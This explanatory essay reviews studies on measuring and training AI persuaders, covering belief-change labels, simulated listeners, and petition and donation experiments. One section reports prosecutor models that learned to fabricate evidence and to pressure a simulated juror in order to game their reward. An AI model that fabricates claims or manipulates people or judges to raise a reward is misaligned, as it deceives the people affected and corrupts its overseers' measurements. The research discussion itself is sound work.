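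The researchers then randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts the model wrote at one of the three stages, texts by GPT-4, or a single sentence stating each topic. Participants gave their views on ten political questions before and after reading.

| What participants read | Average attitude change |
|---|---|
| One sentence stating the topic | 0.056 |
| Texts by the model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
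| Texts by the same model after imitating persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Texts by the same model after preference optimization | 0.185 |
| Texts by GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Imitation raised attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization added 0.03, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

The imitation stage used Anthropic's claims and arguments but not the readers' answers, so its success is not evidence for or against belief change as a training signal. The model may simply have learned to write more like the people and stronger models who produced those arguments. That would also explain why imitation helped this model, which had just learned to write like conspiracy websites, but hardly helped the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, which had not. The only stage that used measured belief change had no detectable benefit.

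### When equally good arguments look different

Each shift in Anthropic's data appears to come from one reader, and two readers can respond very differently to equally good arguments. Suppose that all the arguments for a claim are equally persuasive. Whichever one people read, 10% of them lower their support by a point, 50% don't move, 20% rise by one point, 10% by two and 10% by three. On a scale of whole numbers, "more than two points" means at least three. Two readers can differ by that much in three ways:

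- One falls by a point and the other rises by two (2% of pairs).
- One falls by a point and the other rises by three (2%).
- One doesn't move and the other rises by three (10%).

So 14% of pairs would qualify even though the arguments are equally persuasive. Anthropic collected 23 arguments per claim and had three people read each one, which gives 2,277 pairs of readers who read different arguments for the same claim. About 320 of these would qualify. Across all 56 claims, a trainer would have nearly 18,000 preference pairs in which chance alone decided the winner.

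A few readers would also account for most of the set. In six out of seven qualifying pairs, the winner is an argument whose reader's rating rose by three points. Only about seven of the 69 readers per claim moved that much, and they must have started at 4 or below because the scale ends at 7. The labels therefore partly reflect where readers started. Pairing readers with the same initial answer would remove that problem, but not the chance differences between them.

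Real arguments do differ in quality, so the labels would be somewhat better than chance. Under the spreads assumed earlier (1 point for true effects and 20 for individual changes), the reader who moves further has read the better argument in 51.6% of pairs. Keeping only the one-seventh of pairs with the widest gaps raises this to about 54%. If true effects varied three times as much, the figure for those widest-gap pairs would be 61%.

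Averaged ratings picked the more effective health message 58% of the time, so they might label pairs at least as accurately as single readers do. The two methods would make different kinds of mistakes, though. Adding pairs with new readers tends to cancel out chance differences between readers, but not a taste for long arguments that raters share.

The number of readers therefore matters more than the noise in each label. Even a feature closely tied to arguments' true effects is hard to detect in Anthropic's 3,900 or so responses, as the comparison of the four collections showed. With 56,000 responses, the typical chance correlation falls to 0.004, so a feature that correlated only 0.025 with single readers' shifts would be easy to detect. Making thousands of pairs from the 3,900 responses doesn't help, because it adds no new readers.

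### Other explanations for the missing gain

Dalmiere and colleagues don't mention noise among their explanations. They suggest that imitation may already have taught the model most of what it could learn from Anthropic's arguments, since both stages used the same collection. They also point out that preference optimization does not directly target average attitude change. Their method trains the model to favour each winner over its loser by a set margin, so a pair of readers who differed by three points counts as much as a pair who differed by six. The model can also meet this target by making the losing argument less likely, without learning to write more persuasively. It also gets no feedback on how readers respond to its own arguments.

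Preference optimization may still have helped. The published averages and spreads give a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.06 for its added effect. Imitation added 0.076, so the true benefit of preference optimization could be more than three-quarters as large. By the earlier sample-size formula, reliably detecting a gain of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,570 people per group, and these groups had about 175.

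The statistical analysis has problems too. The planned test assumed that the differences between conditions would be the same whatever people's initial attitudes, and that answers would be about equally spread out in each condition, but neither assumption held. A follow-up analysis allowed for different initial attitudes, but in it the preference-optimized model scores 0.12 below the imitation model for people who started near the middle. This gap is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal group averages and suggests a mistake in the follow-up figures. The researchers did not preregister the study, which they call an oversight, though they say they had settled their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

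GPT-4's personalised arguments changed people's views no more than a single sentence did, which is also surprising because other experiments have found sizeable effects for similar models. Something about the texts or the procedure may have limited what this experiment could detect.

### Rewarding a model for persuading another model

Simulated listeners remove the shortage of readers, because a model can answer the same question millions of times. In *ToMAP*, a small persuader argues with a larger model that starts out opposed to a claim. After each exchange, the listener rates its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim, each from 0 to 4. Asking about both guards against a listener that agrees with everything. If a is its agreement with the claim and b its agreement with the opposite, its overall agreement is

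A = 0.5 + (a − b)/8

The persuader's reward is the change in A as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

reward = (A_after − A_before) / (1 − A_before) if agreement rises

reward = (A_after − A_before) / A_before if it falls

A rise from 0.25 to 0.50 receives a reward of 0.33, while the smaller rise from 0.75 to 0.875 receives 0.50. The researchers reason that further agreement is harder to win from a listener who already mostly agrees. They also subtract small penalties for repetition and for arguments over 200 tokens.

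They compared ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward with the full system, which also gives the persuader a list of likely objections and a prediction of how much the listener accepts each. The table shows the average rise in agreement, on a 0–100 scale, for two persuaders and three listeners. They used only the Qwen2.5 listener in training.

| Persuader and training | Qwen2.5 listener | Llama 3.1 listener | Phi-4 listener |
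|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen, full system | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama, full system | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

Most of the gains carried over to listeners the persuader had not trained with. The exception was the Qwen persuader after ordinary reinforcement learning, which became much better at changing the beliefs of the listener it trained with but worse at changing Phi-4's. People differ from all three listeners in more ways than the listeners differ from one another, so success with several models is weak evidence of success with people.

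In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used a similar set-up. Their persuader argues for a claim, and its reward is the rise in the listener's support on a scale from 1 to 7, after either one message or three rounds. Only the persuader is trained. These are its average gains with the Llama listener used in training and with two other listeners.

| Listener | One message, before training | One message, after | Three rounds, before training | Three rounds, after |
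|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Training helped in every case, but the choice of listener mattered far more. The untrained persuader's single messages had no effect on the Llama listener but moved the Mistral listener by more than a point.

Cheng and You instructed their listeners to be fully rational, following an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion. In this theory, a listener knows that the persuader chooses what to reveal for its own benefit. A strong argument raises the listener's belief, but a weak one lowers it, because the listener infers that the persuader had nothing better. These movements cancel out, so its belief doesn't change on average. Its stated support can still rise slightly because it has to round its belief to one of seven steps, but rounding can add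 no more than 1 point if it always chooses the nearest step. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest persuader they tested, raised the Mistral listener's support by 1.48 points with one message and 1.81 over three rounds. Both increases exceed 1 point, so the instruction evidently didn't make the Mistral listener behave as the theory describes.

### What people checked

Neither study tested whether its trained persuader changed people's minds. In *ToMAP*, human experts read 100 conversations and guessed the simulated listener's final attitude from what it had written. Choosing among five attitudes, they were right 78% of the time. This confirms that the listener's reported attitude usually matched its words, but not that the same arguments would persuade a person.

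Cheng and You recruited 45 people to judge whether a listener's changes of mind were reasonable. Across the three rounds, they approved the direction of the change in 77% to 85% of cases and gave its size an average score of about 5 out of 7. But the listener was talking with DeepSeek-R1, not the trained persuader. A change can also seem reasonable to observers who would not have made it. One judge complained that the listener kept asking questions the persuader had just answered.

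### Warmth moves the model, facts impress people

Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023), in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, compared which arguments changed a simulated listener's mind with which ones people found convincing. They told one copy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to play a climate skeptic and another to persuade it with a particular kind of argument, such as one rich in knowledge or one offering emotional support. They tried each type of argument 100 times at each of three levels of stubbornness, and after each attempt the skeptic said whether it was convinced.

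Only arguments that expressed trust or support convinced a moderately stubborn simulated skeptic more than half the time. Arguments rich in knowledge came fourth, behind those that conveyed admiration. But when crowdworkers compared pairs of arguments, they preferred the knowledge-rich ones by a wide margin. The crowdworkers saw only arguments that had convinced the skeptic, so their disagreement with it might have been larger if they had seen all the arguments.

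The crowdworkers only rated arguments, but in this case their ratings match the evidence about real belief change better than the simulation does. Knowledge was also the strongest mark of successful comments in an earlier Reddit study that Breum and colleagues cite. In the conspiracy experiments, removing the facts from the AI's replies greatly reduced their effect, while rapport seemed to contribute little. A persuader trained against this simulated skeptic would probably have learned to be warm, a habit that critics might instead expect from training on ratings.

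Length may have influenced the skeptic as well. The most successful types of argument tended to be longer, and within each type the successful arguments were slightly longer than the others. Rewriting a sentence or two of the skeptic's instructions also changed its overall resistance. The average chance of success fell by 48% from the soft version to the moderate one, and by 73% from the moderate version to the hard one. The size of a simulated shift therefore means little by itself. The ranking of argument types was more stable, but knowledge arguments did notably worse with the hard skeptic.

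### Newer listeners against real posters

Models newer than Llama 2 also differ from people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) had eight models play ChangeMyView posters and say whether a reply had changed their view. Half of the replies had won a delta, the mark a poster gives for a changed view. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, with GPT-5.5 the most accurate, while guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A single poster's verdict is erratic, so even a perfect listener would have made many errors. But noise in the deltas can't explain why the models agreed with one another much more than with the posters.

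Long replies and replies with links were more likely to persuade both posters and models. Replies that used different vocabulary from the post were more likely to win a delta from the poster, but less likely to persuade the models. Replies with definitive words such as "certainly" were also slightly more likely to persuade posters, but these words had no detectable effect on the models. This correlation is small, but it counts against the idea that only raters reward confidence.

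In Chen and colleagues' study, formatting such as bullet points was associated with almost the same increase in the odds of success for people (6%) as for models (5%), and the figure for people only just missed statistical significance. These results hardly support their further conclusion that models respond more to formatting than people do.

All eight models became harder to persuade when the researchers asked them to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster. When playing the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted many more replies than it wrongly rejected, but this pattern reversed when it predicted the poster's reaction. The researchers suggest that a model playing the poster tends to give in to whoever is addressing it. If so, its reported change of mind is partly politeness, which is also a concern with human participants.

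### Listeners persuaded by repetition

A persuader that gives no arguments can show how easily a listener changes its beliefs. For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Jared Moore and colleagues wrote a persuader that only repeats, at every turn, that the proposition is true or that it is false. This repetition moved an ordinary language-model listener an average of 7.6 points further on a 0–100 scale than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the listener by 89 points, compared with 0.3 for GPT-5.

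With this listener, the repeating persuader ranked above four of the five current models tested. Training a persuader against such a listener could teach it to do little more than repeat its claim. The repetition penalty in ToMAP may have prevented some of this, but repetition still increased late in training under ordinary reinforcement learning.

Moore and colleagues built a better simulated listener by keeping its beliefs outside the language model. The model breaks each message into separate claims, fixed rules use those claims to update a network of related beliefs, and the same model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. Repetition, an obvious trick for a persuader, ranked last in persuading this listener. A language-model judge rated the listener's behaviour about as human-like as real participants' behaviour. But when the researchers compared listeners' final beliefs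 with those of real people who had started from similar positions, the new listener was only marginally more accurate than the ordinary one, and they tested only one proposition. Moore and colleagues don't claim that the new listener is ready to be used to train persuaders.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* infers the listener's belief from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, rather than from what the listener says. This might avoid some of the politeness in stated answers, but it still measures a language model's belief rather than a person's.

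### Fabricated evidence in a simulated courtroom

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) examined what a persuader learns from a simulated listener. They trained small models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The reward was almost entirely the rise in a simulated juror's probability of conviction. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims that the prosecutor had made up.

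With a stubborn juror who started at a 10% probability of conviction, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller of the two main models. Fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. They also learned to exploit the reward by pressing the juror directly for the answer it depended on, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief".

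Honest methods could also raise the reward. Across thousands of simulated trials, both logical appeals and fabrication were associated with larger shifts in belief, after adjusting for the strength of the case and the prosecutor's instructions. Nothing in the reward favoured logic over fabrication. Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate, since later versions of the model were worse at recognising the same invented claims as false.

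The same language model played the juror and, in a separate role, audited the arguments for fabrications. It could flag invented evidence when asked to look for it, even though that evidence had helped convince it as a juror. A developer could use such an audit to penalize fabrications in the reward. Wei and colleagues found that penalties worked best when combined with instructions about acceptable strategies and examples of honest persuasion. Training the prosecutor to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest.

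### A measurement or one more rating?

A simulated shift looks like a measurement because the listener answers the same question before and after the message, and nobody asks it whether the argument was convincing. The effect of adding listeners matters more. By the earlier formula for averaging forecasts, the average of a very large group has a correlation of r/√ρ with the truth, where r is one member's correlation with the truth and ρ is the correlation between any two members.

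If human readers' errors are independent, two readers' shifts share only the argument's true effect, so ρ equals r². Under the spreads assumed earlier, r is 0.05 and ρ is 0.0025, and a large enough group would measure the effect perfectly. Real groups do somewhat worse because their readers share some errors, such as those caused by wanting to please the experimenter.

Simulated listeners share many more errors than human readers do. Suppose, for illustration, that each listener's shifts correlate 0.2 with true effects on people, and any two listeners' shifts correlate 0.5. One listener would then be as informative as about 17 human readers per message, but averaging an unlimited number of listeners would raise the correlation with true effects to only 0.28. Extra listeners would mostly give a more precise measure of what persuades language models. Simulated shifts share this limitation with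 ratings and forecasts, and a developer should expect a persuader to exploit whatever errors the listeners have in common.

When the intended audience is itself a language model, however, a change in that model's answer is the outcome itself. ToMAP mentions customer service and the reviewing of academic papers as areas where people may increasingly need to persuade AI systems.

A developer could train a persuader for human audiences against simulated listeners, then test the finished model on people. This costs much less than measuring every message's effect on people, because the test pools all the conversations into one comparison. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 2-point advantage over the untrained model takes about 1,570 people per group. Moore and colleagues list such a test as future work.

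## Petitions and donations: when changed attitudes do not predict action

Raters, readers and simulated listeners all supply opinions, but many persuaders want people to act, such as by signing a petition, donating, voting or quitting smoking. They measure attitudes because actions are harder to observe. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both after the same conversations to see whether the approaches that change attitudes most also produce the most action.

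### Signing with a real name

The researchers ran two experiments in the UK, with 8,000 participants in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026. Each participant talked with a language model for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, such as one to let asylum seekers work, without revealing this aim. The control group talked about a neutral topic such as recycling. Everyone rated their support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation.

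To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a petition page, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it, and press a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. The table shows how much more the treatment groups did than the control groups.

| Action | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
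| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation rather than elsewhere | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Donated from their own bonus | +£0.08 | not measured |
| Clicked a button up to 100 times to raise money | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

The clicking result depended on a single petition, about child poverty. The others were fairly consistent across petitions.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. The model could stir up empathy and outrage, help the person plan when and how to sign, describe them as someone who acts on their values, lead them through increasingly specific commitments, or ask them to imagine regretting inaction. It could also give facts about the issue, or facts about what one person's action achieves. In the eighth, it could combine any of the other seven.

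All eight strategies increased signing. The combined strategy increased it most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning (21.2) and commitments (20.6). Presenting facts about the issue increased it least, by 16.2 points, although it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes. Effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were indistinguishable from zero. A strategy could therefore get many people to sign without detectably changing what they thought of the petition.

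The first experiment gave a similar result. Facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other persuasive instructions, but the two increased signing about equally, by 12 and 13 points.

### What eight strategies can show

Across the eight strategies, effects on support and signing had a correlation of 0.18 (p = 0.68). Across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, it was 0.05 (p = 0.85). Hackenburg and colleagues describe the two kinds of effect as uncorrelated, a stronger claim than their data justify.

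A correlation based on n points has a 95% interval of roughly

tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

where artanh stretches the correlation onto a scale on which its error is close to a bell curve, and tanh converts it back. With r at 0.18 and n at 8, the interval runs from −0.60 to 0.79. The first experiment's interval is −0.47 to 0.55, and it should really be wider because the 15 combinations used only three types of instruction. Neither experiment rules out the correlation of 0.25 estimated for ratings of health messages, or a considerably higher one.

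The researchers' test for differences in signing among the eight strategies gave a statistic of 22.4, where chance alone would produce about 7. Roughly two-thirds of the variation in the measured effects is therefore real, which suggests that the strategies' true effects on signing have a standard deviation of about 2 points. By the selection formula, choosing the best of eight strategies with a perfect signal would gain 2.8 points over an average strategy. Choosing by attitude change would gain about 0.5 points if the correlation is 0.18, but the interval allows a loss of up to 1.7 or a gain of up to 2.2. Narrowing that range would take many more strategies, and more participants would not have helped much.

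The result for facts about the issue is firmer. This strategy raised signing by about 4 points less than the other strategies did on average, a gap that is unlikely to be chance with about 1,000 people per strategy. A developer who chose it based on attitude change would have picked the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, though it was still fairly effective.

These results may be compatible with O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, although they seem to conflict with its finding that messages rank in much the same order by their effects on attitudes as by their effects on behaviour. O'Keefe studied variations in messages, while several of the eight strategies are techniques for getting people to act on views they already hold. For example, planning to sign a petition this evening gives people no new reason to support it. Attitude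 change may therefore be a reasonable guide for choosing between two arguments, but a poor guide to whether an argument or a plan will lead to more action.

### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. They checked whether this difference arose because supporters near the top of the seven-point scale had little room to move up, and concluded that it did not.

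In an invented example, half of 200 people support a petition and half oppose it. One chatbot gives facts that raise the opponents' support from 2 to 3 on the seven-point scale, but only five more people sign. Another helps people plan when to sign, which changes nobody's attitude but adds 30 signatures, all from supporters. The first chatbot scores higher on average attitude change because it raises support by half a point across the whole group. A reward model trained on that measure would learn almost entirely from people who are unlikely to sign, while one trained on signatures would learn mostly from people who already supported the petition.

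The effects on signing may have varied little between strategies for a simpler reason. Every strategy involved drawing people's attention to a petition and asking them to sign it, while the control group talked about something else, so much of the effect may come from that attention and request. The researchers suggest that getting people into such a conversation may be harder than finding the right technique, since these participants were paid to talk.

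### Reports of having learned something

Participants also rated how much they had learned from the conversation, from 0 to 100. Across the eight strategies, the average rating correlated at 0.85 with the effect on support for the petition (0.36 to 0.97 by the same formula). In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.87. The correlations with signing were −0.16 and −0.15, both indistinguishable from zero.

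People's own reports can therefore be a useful guide to attitude change, even though polls that ask directly whether something changed their minds often get the direction wrong. People have less opportunity to declare their loyalties when asked about learning, and random assignment gives each strategy a similar mix of supporters and opponents. A developer could collect these ratings cheaply, without asking anyone's opinion beforehand. But the ratings predicted the average effects of strategies, each measured in about 1,000 people, and may be much worse at ranking individual replies.

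Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that people's sense of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. People's suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Training a reward model on how much people say they learned would therefore do little to make it score true claims above invented ones.

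The same study included a fundraising experiment with 2,888 people, who could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Others talked by text with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI had a large effect on behaviour with instructions to give facts about the action itself, but the experiment tested only one AI strategy, so it doesn't show that the facts caused the effect.

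Participants' explanations are inconclusive. They rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive tactics the researchers asked about. The gaps were largest for helping them plan and drawing them into commitments, although the AI was instructed to rely on facts about impact. The researchers caution that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and found no detectable effect of either the AI or the canvassers on new donations. This matters less to a charity than fading attitudes would to a political campaign, because the charity already has the first donation, while the campaign needs people's attitudes to stay changed until they vote.

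### Petitions that read better and did no better

Ratings can fail to predict signatures too. In 2023, Change.org gave petition writers in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to a built-in AI writing tool ten weeks before writers in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compares how petitions changed in the first three countries and in Australia over the same period.

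Access to the tool lengthened the median petition from 110 words to about 165 and made its vocabulary more varied. People rated petitions written with access 0.86 standard deviations more persuasive. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen petition written with access would be rated above one written without it about 73% of the time. But the share of petitions that reached ten signatures, about 28% overall, fell by 4.65 percentage points (95% interval 1.55 to 7.74).

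Before the tool arrived, petitions rated more persuasive tended to do better. Afterwards, the ratings predicted success only weakly, or higher-rated petitions even did worse. Perhaps this is because a well-written petition used to come from someone who cared enough to spend an evening on it and then send it to everyone they knew, whereas the tool lets people produce a polished petition without that commitment. If so, polish became an exploitable feature even though nobody had trained the tool on ratings of petitions.

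A change in who was writing petitions probably doesn't explain the result, since participation stayed about the same and people who had written petitions before the tool was available also did worse once they had access to it. But signatures also depend on how many people see a petition, so the fall doesn't prove that the AI-assisted text was less persuasive to those who read it.

### Likes as a training signal

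In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) took their training signal from behaviour. They paired tweets from the same company account that had similar content, appeared within 45 days of each other and differed substantially in likes. In each of the 1.57 million pairs, they treated the tweet with more likes as the more persuasive one.

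A like is a small public gesture that takes one click. People like tweets because they are funny, pretty or about a favourite brand, and nobody asks them whether the tweet was convincing, so a like is not a rating of persuasiveness. It doesn't measure belief change either, since nobody knows what the person thought beforehand. Many people who like a company's tweet presumably follow the company because they already approve of it. A like is also seldom the action the company wants, which is usually a purchase.

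The number of likes also depends on how many people saw the tweet. Matching by account and date removes some of the difference in audience size but can't correct for the platform showing one tweet more widely than the other. The content isn't always closely matched either. In one pair from Southern Utah University, the less popular tweet suggested things to do after exams and the more popular one recommended hot springs near the campus. A model could learn from this pair that students like hot springs. In about 700,000 of the pairs, one or both tweets could include an image, which may explain some of the difference in likes.

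Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter open model to predict likes and to rewrite unpopular tweets. It picked the more popular of two tweets from companies it had not trained on 77% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4o with ten examples, so likes evidently follow patterns that a model can learn. The evidence that its rewritten tweets are better is weaker, because the judge was another model trained on the same collection of likes, including the test examples, and nobody posted the rewrites to see whether people liked them.

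The researchers also tested whether the skill carried over to Anthropic's before-and-after data. They gave the model a reader's first opinion and the argument, and asked it to predict the reader's final opinion. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the real answers, compared with 0.07 for the same model before training and 0.51 for GPT-4o. But a reader's final opinion depends heavily on their first one, so a rule that repeated the first answer might do as well. Having the model predict the change in opinion would have been a better test of whether it could judge persuasion.

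### Judgement, belief or action

A developer has to decide what the model is for before choosing how to score it. If an app helps students prepare speeches for a debating competition, the judges' opinion is the outcome, and ratings by similar judges measure it directly. An agency correcting a false rumour about a vaccine wants to change what people believe, so it should measure belief, preferably weeks later. A charity that wants donations should count donations. If it trained its chatbot on attitude change instead, the chatbot might win over sceptics who never give and neglect supporters who would have given if asked.

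Counting actions can require large samples. If about 40% of people sign, the earlier sample-size formula gives roughly 9,400 people per strategy to detect a difference of 2 percentage points. A model rewarded only for signatures is also rewarded equally whether or not the signer agrees with the petition. It could learn to lead people through small commitments until refusing becomes awkward, and a signature count would not distinguish these people from those who signed out of conviction. Measuring support for the petition as well as signatures would help to detect this.

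Stated intentions might be a compromise that is easier to measure than behaviour, since O'Keefe found them especially good at indicating which message would change behaviour more. The petition experiments could be used to check this for AI conversations, because participants said whether they wished to sign before they went to the page where they could.
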